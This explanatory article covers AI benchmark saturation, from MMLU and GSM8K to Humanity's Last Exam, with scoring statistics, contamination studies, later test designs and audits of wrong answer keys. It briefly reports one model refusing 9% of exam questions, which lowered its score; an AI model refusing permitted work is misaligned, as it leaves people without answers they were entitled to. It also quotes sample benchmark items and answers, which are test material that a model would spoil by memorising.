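# Benchmark saturation and the building of harder AI tests such as Humanity's Last Exam

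## What saturation is, and how MMLU and GSM8K reached it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Most benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, resemble school exams. The model answers a list of questions, a program checks each answer against a key, and the score is accuracy, the percentage of answers that match. Developers publish these scores with major releases, and customers and policymakers also rely on them.

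Scores on a popular benchmark tend to rise until the best models are all near the maximum. The benchmark is then saturated, meaning its results no longer show which of those models is better. This happened to two of the most widely used tests of the early 2020s, MMLU, which covers academic and professional knowledge, and GSM8K, which covers school arithmetic. Researchers responded with harder tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions released in January 2025.

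### Why scores near the top carry little information

A model's score on 1,000 questions estimates its accuracy on the much larger pool of questions that the test's makers could have asked. If the model's true accuracy is p and the test has n questions, the standard error of the score (its typical distance from p due to the random selection of questions) is √(p(1 − p)/n). If two models score 90% and 91% on 1,000 questions, their standard errors are 0.95 and 0.90 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squares, 1.31 points, which is larger than the second model's 1-point lead. By the usual 95% convention, the gap would have to exceed about 2.6 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Confirming a 1-point lead between these models by the same convention would take about 6,600 questions.

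Because both models answer the same questions, an analyst can compare them somewhat more precisely by looking only at the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If there are 50 of these and they split 30 to 20, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.7 points, but a 1-point lead is still unconvincing.

As scores rise toward 100%, the room for improvement shrinks faster than the sampling error. On a 1,000-question test, a model that scores 50% has 50 points left to gain, or about 32 standard errors. At 98%, only 2 points are left, which is fewer than five standard errors, and any comparison with a better model depends on about 20 questions. If the answer key is wrong for some of those, the highest score a perfect model could get, called the ceiling, is below 100%, and the real room for improvement is even smaller.

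### Two tests and their scores

MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, was itself a replacement for earlier benchmarks. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) noted that models had outperformed people on GLUE, a 2018 collection of language tasks, within a year, and had matched them on its harder successor about a year after its release. They designed MMLU to be broader, with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students gathered the questions from free online sources such as practice papers for medical licensing exams. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. One high-school mathematics question uses three invented units. It says that 4 daps equal 7 yaps and 5 yaps equal 3 baps, and asks how many daps equal 42 baps. The options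 are 28, 21, 40 and 30, and the answer is 40.

GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters (the values adjusted during training), scored 43.9% on MMLU. Crowdworkers scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert-level accuracy at 89.8% without having a panel of experts take the test. They used 95th-percentile scores on the real exams where available, such as about 87% for the US medical licensing exam, and made educated guesses for the rest. Later reports treated the estimate as the human benchmark.

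OpenAI released GSM8K a year later, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). It has 8,500 word problems, 7,500 for training models and 1,000 for testing them. Each takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic, and the model has to produce a number instead of picking an option. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, so each person gets 6. The paper includes no measured human score, but Cobbe and colleagues wrote that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem. After training, a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from how scores grew with model size, a method they rightly called naive, and estimated that a score of 80% would take 10¹⁶ parameters, more than 50,000 times as many as GPT-3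 had.

The later scores in the table come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), Google's *Gemini* (2023) and *ChatGLM* (2024). *ChatGLM* describes a Chinese model family and also lists results for several versions of GPT-4.

| Date | Model | MMLU | GSM8K | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 43.9% | – | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| October 2021 | GPT-3 family, 6 billion parameters | – | 20.6% | Cobbe and colleagues |
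| Before March 2023 | Best earlier models, with special tuning | 75.2% | 87.3% | OpenAI |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.4% | 92.0% | OpenAI |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra | 90.04% | 94.4% | Google |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 86.7% | 95.6% | *ChatGLM* |

GSM8K thus passed 90% after 17 months and MMLU after 39. But Gemini Ultra's 90.04% on MMLU came from a different procedure than GPT-4's 86.4%. Google had Gemini Ultra write out several worked answers to each question (for example, 8 or 32) and used the consensus answer if enough of them agreed, or a single direct answer if not. GPT-4 was shown five example questions and then asked for the letter of the answer. Some of the gap may be due to the procedure rather than the model.

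MMLU scores then seem to have plateaued. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that nearly all the strongest models of early and mid-2024 scored between 86% and 87%. The GPT-4 versions in *ChatGLM* are clearer evidence, because they show one product improving over 13 months in ways that MMLU barely measured. Its MMLU score went from 86.4% to 84.7% and back to 86.7%, while its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 52.9% to 73.4%.

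### What drove the scores up

The first gains on MMLU came from larger models. In 2020, the three smaller versions of GPT-3, with up to 13 billion parameters, all scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, no better than guessing, and only the largest version did clearly better. But size was not the only way to improve, since UnifiedQA, a model with 11 billion parameters and extra training on other question-answering datasets, beat the largest GPT-3 with 48.9%. Public documents are not enough to work out how much of the later improvement came from scale, because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or the amount of computation used to train it.

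Writing out the reasoning made a large difference on GSM8K. A language model produces its answer piece by piece, so writing out the steps lets it build on its own intermediate results. When Cobbe and colleagues trained their 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final number, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. They also had models write 100 solutions to each problem and trained a second model, a verifier, to choose the best one, which helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. The estimate of 10¹⁶ parameters was for a fixed method, but the method changed. Written reasoning helped less on MMLU, because its questions rely on recall. Wang and colleagues noted that most models did better on it when they answered directly.

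Developers also trained models for the tests. OpenAI included part of GSM8K's practice problems in GPT-4's training data. This was allowed, since those problems are meant for training, but it means GPT-4 had already seen the format when it scored 92.0%. Google showed how sensitive scores can be to related training data, using HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. A hundred additional training steps on web extracts related to HellaSwag's training set raised Gemini Ultra's score to 96.0%, above the 92.3% that Google measured for GPT-4.

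The remaining possible explanation is contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies in a model's training data. OpenAI found that portions of BIG-bench, another large collection of tasks, were in GPT-4's training set, and left that benchmark out of its results. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote a new version of GSM8K from scratch to find out how much contamination had inflated scores on the original.

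Scale AI, a data company, made its own version of GSM8K, called GSM1k, which has 1,205 problems. Human annotators wrote them without help from any language model, after seeing three GSM8K problems of the required length. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and Scale AI discarded any problem where their answer differed from the intended one. It kept the test set private so that no model could be trained on it.

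The experiment depends on GSM1k and GSM8K being equally hard. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems and 4.07 GSM8K problems, so GSM1k is, if anything, slightly easier. Two older models whose training data predate GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

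The worst-affected models scored 8 points lower on the new problems. With accuracies near 80% on tests of this length, chance can produce a gap of about 3.4 points, so chance alone does not explain the largest drops. The Phi and Mistral families showed drops at nearly every size and version, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or none. Even Phi-2, a small model that lost 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems, which it cannot have seen before.

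Memorisation explains only part of the drops. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the exact text of GSM8K's test questions, a rough sign of whether the questions were in its training data. This probability had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the size of the drop. But one model with a large drop assigned the text a rather low probability, and the Llemma models, whose public training data contain a few GSM8K problems, had barely any drop in score. The team suspects that developers also gather training material that resembles a benchmark, or keep whichever version of a model scores best on it.

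The leading models' GSM8K scores were therefore a fair guide to how they handled new problems of the same kind, even if they had seen questions from the benchmark. Contamination and related effects may account for several percentage points in some smaller models' scores, but they cannot explain a rise from around 20% to above 90%.

### The first replacements

Wang and colleagues built MMLU-Pro mostly from MMLU questions. They tested eight small open models on MMLU and removed 5,886 questions that more than four of them answered correctly. This was a loose form of the difficulty filter, the rule that a question is included only if current AI models fail it. They added harder science and engineering problems from other collections and had GPT-4 Turbo write more wrong options, so most questions have ten choices and a guess is right about one time in ten. Experts removed faulty questions, including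 MMLU questions whose listed answer was wrong.

MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions. GPT-4o led at launch in June 2024 with 72.6%. It beat GPT-4 Turbo by 9 points on the new test but by only 1 point on MMLU, so MMLU-Pro restored the separation between models that MMLU had lost. Step-by-step reasoning also helped again, improving GPT-4o's score by 19%.

GPQA (Google-Proof Q&A), from November 2023, is difficult because its questions require expertise. According to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions, and highly skilled and motivated people from outside the field scored 34%. GPT-4 initially scored 35.7%, about the same as those outsiders, and its April 2024 version scored 49.3%, according to *ChatGLM*.

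The next jump was larger. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) lists scores on GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, of 38.8% for GPT-4 at launch and between 82.9% and 87.7% for the five best models in its 2025 data. Each of those five is within 2.3 points of the next. Even on the full 448-question GPQA set, scores at that level would have to differ by about 4.5 points to rule out chance with 95% confidence. So about two years after its release, GPQA Diamond could no longer rank neighbouring models at the top.

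### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues looked for the same pattern across 60 text-only benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but lower, they call it stagnation, because a new training method or a better architecture may still separate the models.

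To measure this, the study subtracts the fifth-best score from the best and divides the gap by the standard error of the difference. If R is that ratio, the saturation index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is tiny relative to the error and close to 0 when it is large. The top five scores on MATH-500 ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92. Humanity's Last Exam has an index of 0.22, with 11.4 points between first and fifth. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached 0.7 or more, which the study calls high saturation.

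That count of nearly half is less reliable than it looks. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, the formula replaces the number of questions with its square root, so 500 questions count as about 22 and the error grows. With the true number, MATH-500's index falls to roughly 0.14, which is low on the study's scale, even though a 1-point gap on 500 questions is still within chance. When Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice, the ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category. The index also leaves out the second half of the definition. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, gets 0.99 with its leaders at around 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues describe as stagnation. It is safer to conclude that bunching at the top is widespread and that some of it has nothing to do with a ceiling.

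Benchmarks also saturate early. Of those less than two years old, 42.9% were already in the saturated group, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years, and the difference was not statistically significant. In a joint analysis of all the features, age and the number of questions had the most consistent association with saturation. The association with the number of questions is partly built in, because the index uses the standard error, which depends on that number.

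Benchmarks with private test data were as saturated as public ones, but the comparison had only four private benchmarks against 56 public ones, so only a very large difference could have shown up. Benchmarks that experts had written or selected were less saturated than crowdsourced ones. Age may explain part of that gap, since the crowdsourced benchmarks were significantly older, although the expert-made ones also looked less saturated at similar ages. Experts probably write harder questions as well, so the gap may be due to difficulty.

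A correlational study like this can show how often leading models score close together and which benchmark features tend to accompany that, but not whether any of those features delays saturation, because the benchmarks differ in too many other ways. GSM1k is better evidence on the value of secrecy because it compares a public test with a hidden one of nearly equal difficulty. Its results for the strongest models agree with the study's. Those models did about as well on the hidden problems as on the public ones, so GSM8K would probably have saturated at about the same time even if it had never been published.

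## How Humanity's Last Exam and later hard tests were built, and how scores rose

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, built Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) with Scale AI. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, is also the lead author of MMLU. He told the New York Times that the idea for HLE came from a conversation with Elon Musk, who thought MMLU's questions were too easy. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) described the method and first results in *Humanity's Last Exam*. A revised account appeared in the journal *Nature* as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

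### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

HLE's organisers asked specialists to write new questions, whereas MMLU had reused existing practice questions. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

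Each question needed a short answer that a specialist would accept as the only correct one and that a quick web search would not find. Contributors also had to supply a full written solution. The organisers banned open-ended questions, matters of opinion and anything related to weapons of mass destruction. In the final test, 24% of the questions are multiple-choice with at least five options, and the rest require an exact answer, such as a number or a name. About 14% of all the questions include an image that the model has to interpret.

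Before submitting a question, contributors had to run it through the difficulty filter, which tested it on several leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every model had to get an exact-answer question wrong, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. The appendix to Phan and colleagues' paper gives this rule, but the main text says the models had to do worse on average than random guessing on multiple-choice questions. For example, if one of four models solves a five-option question, the question passes the appendix's rule but fails the main text's, because the models' average of 25% is above the 20% expected from guessing.

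The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Some attempts were probably revisions of the same question, because contributors could change a question and try again. When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged contributors to revise the question, for example by adding more answer options.

Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then read the 13,000 questions. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, mainly to help its author make it clearer and harder to dispute. About 6,000 candidates remained. In the second round, organisers and expert reviewers they had trained chose the final questions from those rated good or outstanding. They published most of these and kept a private test set to check later whether developers had fitted their models to the public questions.

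An early version of *Humanity's Last Exam* lists 3,000 public questions. After the release, the organisers asked the public to report problems, and the set shrank to 2,500. Outside audits still found enough faults to prompt corrected editions. Mathematics makes up 41% of the final set, so the overall score depends heavily on mathematical ability. The next largest subjects are biology and medicine (11%), computer science (10%), physics (9%) and the humanities and social sciences (9%).

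### A sample question and how a model marks it

One of the published sample questions is about hummingbirds, which have a pair of small oval bones embedded in the sheet of tendon that attaches one of the tail muscles. The question asks how many paired tendons these bones support. Few people outside bird anatomy would know how to work this out, but the answer is a single digit that a marker can check without any expertise. Other samples ask for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone, or for the closed syllables in a verse of the Hebrew Psalms according to recent research on medieval pronunciation.

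All the models being tested get the same instructions, which are to explain their reasoning, give a final answer and state their confidence in it from 0% to 100%. A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, then extracts the final answer and compares it with the answer key. Simple text matching would not work, because a model may write 0.5 where the key has 1/2. Its instructions are therefore to accept equivalent forms and small rounding differences, and not to solve the problem itself. This makes marking cheap and fairly consistent, but it also means a correct answer counts as wrong whenever the key is wrong.

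### Why the first scores were so low

The table shows some of the first results. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini could not process images, so their scores cover only the questions without images.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | All | 2.7% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | All | 4.1% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | All | 4.6% | 88% |
| o1 | All | 8.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Text only | 8.5% | 73% |
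| o3-mini | Text only | 13.4% | 80% |

These scores are a weaker measure of the models' knowledge than they seem. The filter removed questions that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro or o1 could answer, so those four models were bound to do badly on the rest. If the organisers had filtered with weaker models, the same four would have scored higher on the resulting test with the same knowledge.

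The scores are above zero mainly because models do not give the same answer every time. If a model gets a question right one time in five, it has an 80% chance of failing when the contributor tries the question out and a 20% chance of succeeding in the official run. Guessing also raises scores. A program that picked at random on the multiple-choice questions and left everything else blank would score up to 4.8%, higher than three of the models in the table scored. The *Nature* paper therefore warns that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

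The filter also makes some comparisons unfair. It used o1 but not DeepSeek-R1 to select the questions, so R1 had an advantage unrelated to its ability. o3-mini had the same advantage, although it was also a newer model.

Calibration error measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its accuracy. To calculate it, evaluators group answers by stated confidence and find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. They square the gaps, average them and take the square root. If a model's stated confidence is 90% on every question and it gets 5% right, its calibration error is 85%. GPT-4o's error of 89% at an accuracy of 2.7% implies that its stated confidence was typically about 90%.

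This result is more informative than the accuracy scores, because the filter forced accuracy down, but the models could still have reported low confidence on questions they could not answer. However, the filter selects for questions with a tempting wrong answer, so models may be better calibrated on ordinary questions.

Later models improved unevenly. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 21.6% accuracy with a calibration error of 72%, so its stated confidence was still around 90%. GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached 25.3% accuracy with a calibration error of 50%. Its accuracy was 17 points higher than o1's, and its calibration error was 33 points lower. Higher accuracy can explain only about half of that drop, so the rest must come from lower stated confidence.

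### How the scores rose

Scores from models that can search the web or run code aren't directly comparable with scores from models that rely only on what they learned in training. Scale AI's official leaderboard covers only runs without tools, and Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* is an attempt to cover the others. Some developers also report scores for only the text questions, which are about 86% of the set.

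The first big jump in scores came from a system with tools. Within weeks of HLE's release, OpenAI introduced deep research, which searches the web and writes reports. McKenna (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s deep research can complete 26% of Humanity’s Last Exam* that it scored 26%. Headlines compared this with the scores of models without web access, which made progress look faster than it was. GPT-5 reached about the same score without tools six months later.

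The next table gives leading full-set scores since then. The late 2025 figures are from Google's and OpenAI's launch announcements. R&D World (2026) collected the scores for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Mythos 5 from Anthropic's reports. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* took the score for Kimi K3.1 Pro from the launch table of its Chinese developer, Moonshot.

| Date | Model | Without tools | With tools | Source |
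|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | – | Phan and colleagues |
| February 2025 | OpenAI deep research | – | 26% | McKenna |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | – | *Nature* paper |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5% | 45.8% | Google |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 36.6% | 50.0% | OpenAI |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | R&D World |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | R&D World |
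| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | 70.0% | LLM Reference |

One aggregator lists a higher score, 74.2%, for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. That figure is unconfirmed and may come from a run with tools, so the table omits it.

Without tools, the best score more than doubled between August 2025 and June 2026. The last increase, from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, was only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. With 2,500 questions, two scores near 58% have to differ by about 2.7 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With tools, Mythos 5 scored slightly lower than Mythos Preview.

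Tools raise scores by several points, but the gain varies. They added 10.8 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 41.4% without them, and 5.5 points for Mythos 5, so subtracting a fixed amount from Kimi K3.1 Pro's 70.0% would not reliably estimate its score without tools. Kimi's lead of more than 5 points over the Claude models is too large to be chance, but developers choose their own tools, computing budgets and grading models, and those choices could account for some of it.

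Anthropic's procedure shows how many choices a developer makes in running HLE. A web page of notes on the Mythos Preview results, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, describes a run in which the model could search, open web pages and execute code, using up to 3 million tokens (word fragments) in total. Since HLE's questions are public, the model might find the answers online. Anthropic therefore blocked websites known to discuss the test and had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, read every transcript for signs that an answer had come from one. Anthropic marked confirmed cases as wrong. A developer that skipped these checks could get a higher score with an equally capable model.

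Independent runs can also produce different scores. Claude Fable 5 is the version of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, and Anthropic's figures for the two are effectively the same. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 only 53%, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI. The model had refused 9% of the questions. If those refusals counted as wrong answers, it got about 58% of the remaining questions right, close to Anthropic's figure of 59.0%, and the safeguards would explain nearly all of the difference.

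Longer reasoning is another possible source of gains. The *Nature* paper sorted several models' responses by length and found that accuracy rose steadily with each doubling, up to about 16,000 tokens, and then fell. The paper suggests that a larger reasoning budget is not always better. But models probably write the most on the questions they find hardest, so accuracy could fall among the longest responses even if the extra reasoning helped. A better test would give the same model different budgets on the same questions.

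### The forecast of 50% by the end of 2025

Phan and colleagues expected fast progress, writing that models could plausibly exceed 50% on HLE by the end of 2025. They did not specify whether scores achieved with tools would count.

The leading developers' models fell short of 50% on the full set without tools. Google's best result that year was 41.0%, from Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that spends longer on each question. Claude Mythos Preview was well past 50% by April 2026, so by this measure the forecast was only a few months early. With tools, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 50.0% in December 2025, matching the threshold but not exceeding it. xAI had already reported 50.7% for Grok 4 Heavy with tools in July, but only on the text-only questions. The same system scored 44.4% on the full set.

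The forecast was good, given that the best model had scored 13.4% on the test. It was also cautious, because it said only that the outcome was plausible. The *Nature* paper, accepted in November 2025, omits the forecast.

The journal version also drops the claim, made in the preprint's abstract, that HLE is meant to be the "final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". The *Nature* abstract calls it an expert-level benchmark instead, and the full name appears only once in the main text, as what the initials originally stood for. The change was sensible, because the best scores with tools were already around 50% by the time the paper came out, and there was no obvious reason why someone could not write a harder exam.

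According to both versions, a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on questions with definite, checkable answers. It would not by itself show that a model can do research independently or has artificial general intelligence, because researchers also have to decide which questions to ask and often work on problems with no known answer. According to the *Nature* paper, HLE should speed up the move to more open-ended tests.

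### Three later designs

One way to make a test harder is to use problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had an existing test called FrontierMath, made up of very difficult mathematics problems with known answers, but scores were rising quickly towards the maximum. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier in early 2026. Fable 5 later reached 88% on the second version of that tier.

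For FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI collected research questions that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to answer. It chose problems where a program can check a proposed solution, so the benchmark needs no answer key, and models cannot have memorised solutions that do not exist yet. In March 2026, Epoch AI announced the first success, by GPT-5.4 Pro on a problem about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. The benchmark gives little information about models that solve none of the problems, and a problem loses much of its value as a test once someone publishes the solution.

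MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with the evaluation organisation METR, uses tasks that can be made harder as models improve. An AI agent can run a program but cannot see its source code, and has to write a new program that behaves identically. Automated tests compare the outputs of the two. Once models can rebuild small programs, the testers can move on to larger ones without inventing new questions or writing answers. In the first results, from April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI and METR estimated that this would take a human engineer weeks. Gotree's source code is public, so the model may have seen it in training.

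*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind in November 2026, instead tests how consistently models handle tasks that most people find simple. In one prompt, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The test has 544 prompts, in 136 families of four closely related variants.

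The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, which would normally count as saturation. When a model had to get all four variants in a family right, the five models' average fell to 85.8%, with scores ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The stricter rule therefore separates models that score almost the same on single tries. Across all 18 models in the study, 73% of the wrong answers were on visual tasks, where extra reasoning helped much less than on text.

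Much of the fall is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The stricter score is still useful for automating tasks that have to work every time. But it does not show how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues also filtered for difficulty. They built each family from a prompt that at least one of five recent models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and favoured prompts where a failure would look absurd.

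## How wrong answer keys distort the scores

The answer keys of HLE, MMLU and GSM8K all contain mistakes, so models lose points on questions they solve correctly. If a share r of the questions have a wrong key, and a model never gives the same wrong answer as the key, its score is (1 − r) times its true accuracy, so it can score at most 1 − r. With wrong keys on 15% of the questions, a perfect model scores 85%, and a model with a true accuracy of 70% scores 59.5%.

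The loss grows as models improve. With the same 15% of keys wrong, a model whose true accuracy is 10% loses only 1.5 points. Wrong keys therefore hardly affected HLE's first results, but they matter a good deal now that the best scores are around 60% without tools and 70% with them.

In practice, models match some wrong keys. They can guess the listed option, make the same mistake as the question's author or memorise the published key. If a share r of the keys is wrong and a model with true accuracy a matches a share m of those wrong keys, its score is (1 − r)a + rm. A score above 1 − r is therefore possible, but it would suggest that the model had seen the answers or that the estimate of r was too high.

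### Why a difficulty filter collects wrong keys

A question with a wrong key nearly always passes a difficulty filter, because the filter counts the models' correct answers as failures. Suppose that 3% of the 70,000 attempts logged for HLE had a wrong key, and that all 2,100 of these passed. About 13,000 attempts passed in total, so wrong keys would make up about 16% of the questions that went to human reviewers, more than five times their share before the filter.

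The 3% is an assumption, and the 70,000 attempts include retries. If those attempts came from only 35,000 different questions, 3% would be 1,050 questions, and about 8% of the questions that passed would have wrong keys. But retries may also have created errors, because a contributor who keeps rewording a question until the models fail can end up with one that no longer fits its answer.

Stronger models make the problem worse. If only 5% of the 70,000 attempts had passed, the same 2,100 wrong keys would make up 60% of the 3,500 questions left. Anyone who builds a harder test this way needs much better human checking just to keep the error rate the same.

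### Errors in MMLU and GSM8K

MMLU's makers did not use a difficulty filter, but its key still has errors. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025) rechecked 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects. They looked for unclear wording, wrong keys, and questions with no correct option or more than one. They estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. In virology, 57% of the questions they checked were faulty.

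If models never matched the key on faulty questions, MMLU's ceiling would be about 93.5%, and the best models of 2024, which scored 86% to 87%, would have answered about 92.5% of the sound questions correctly. The real ceiling is probably higher, because the key can still have the right answer to an unclear question. Errors therefore explain part of the plateau, but those models also got some sound questions wrong. In some of the subjects with the most errors, removing the faulty questions changed the order of the leading models. But only 43 sound virology questions were left, so chance could easily have changed the order there.

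The evidence for GSM8K is stronger. For *GSM8K-Platinum* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues ran a range of leading models on all 1,319 problems in the released test set and inspected the 219 where at least one model disagreed with the answer key. They removed 110, mostly for ambiguity, corrected the key for 10 and left 99 unchanged. About 9% of the test was therefore faulty, although very few problems had a key that was simply wrong. The true share may be higher, because the method cannot catch a faulty problem on which every model agreed with the key.

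On the original GSM8K test, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 405B each made 45 errors, a score of 96.6%. On the cleaned version, Claude made 2 errors and Llama made 17, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Their original scores were equal because Llama agreed with the answer key more often on the faulty problems. It may have seen those problems in training or read the ambiguous ones as their writers did. GSM8K could still distinguish the two models, but the faulty problems hid the difference.

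### FutureHouse's audit of HLE and the organisers' reply

HLE's organisers expected some errors and offered rewards to people who reported them. When this bug bounty closed in March 2025, Phan and colleagues removed the questions that the public had correctly flagged. They also removed questions that a model could answer only with web search, if the answers were easy to find. Models scored about the same on the smaller set, but this is weak evidence that the errors had been harmless, because at accuracies near 10% even thorough removal of faulty questions would barely change the scores.

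According to Phan and colleagues, the original reviewers did not have to verify a contributor's full solution if that would take more than five minutes. The rule is understandable, since checking all 13,000 questions at an hour each would have taken one person more than six years of full-time work. But reviewers therefore took many answers on trust, and the earlier filter had let nearly every wrong key through.

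In July 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of HLE's text-only biology and chemistry questions. It found that 29% of them, plus or minus 3.7 points, had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* says the audit combined human review with AI-backed analysis. The margin of error looks too narrow, because a simple random sample would need nearly 600 questions to achieve it at 95% confidence, and HLE has fewer than 500 in these subjects. The uncertainty is larger unless FutureHouse checked most of them.

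One HLE question that FutureHouse disputes asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, element 118, which sits below radon in the noble-gas column of the periodic table. FutureHouse objected that researchers have made only five atoms of it and have not measured its properties. Theory predicts that it would be a solid, and some chemists argue that it is too reactive to count as noble. Published estimates of the Earth's noble gases, including one from 2002, leave it out. HLE therefore marks a model wrong for answering radon, even though the literature supports that answer.

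The question's writer could reply that oganesson belongs to the noble-gas column whatever its properties, so this is a trick question with a disputed answer. Another question has an answer that is closer to a plain mistake. It asks how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable after someone punctures it in a sterile environment, and the official answer is one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the US pharmacy standard as setting that limit for vials and requiring the contents of an ampoule to be used immediately.

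FutureHouse blamed the errors on the incentive to write questions that models would fail. The organisers replied in a revised version of their paper. Students had worked through a sample of 200 questions, and the organisers had removed or revised questions with faults like those the students found before auditing a second sample of 200. In the second sample, experts rejected 15.4% of the official answers after review, a measure called the expert disagreement rate. With 200 questions, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way.

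After FutureHouse's audit, Phan and colleagues ran another review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate would have been 25% if a single dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question. They argue that such rates are normal for expert-level tests, citing research in which physicians often disagreed about complex health questions.

The 15.4% and the 29% therefore measure different things. The 15.4% is the share of answers across all subjects that experts still rejected after discussion, while the 29% is the share that conflict with published work in two subjects where errors may be more common. When one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, the organisers' figure for roughly the same subjects is 25%. That is within the uncertainty of FutureHouse's figure, so the two sides mostly disagree about how much dissent makes an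 answer wrong.

The organisers' defence is only partly convincing, because their own rules required each question to have an answer that specialists would accept as the only correct one. Questions whose answers experts dispute fail that standard, even if nobody can prove the answer key wrong.

### HLE-Verified

The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), came from Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. It covered all 2,500 questions. Outside experts first judged each question, its answer and its written solution separately. Several AI models also attempted each question repeatedly, to show where their answers differed from the key. In-house experts then decided what to do with each question, and kept 668 unchanged.

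Two independent teams of experts proposed corrections to the questions that seemed repairable. Models generated more, and the in-house experts chose or combined the proposals to produce 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are classed as uncertain and may still be correct. The researchers repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they could settle disputes more reliably, and put doubtful questions from other fields in the uncertain group.

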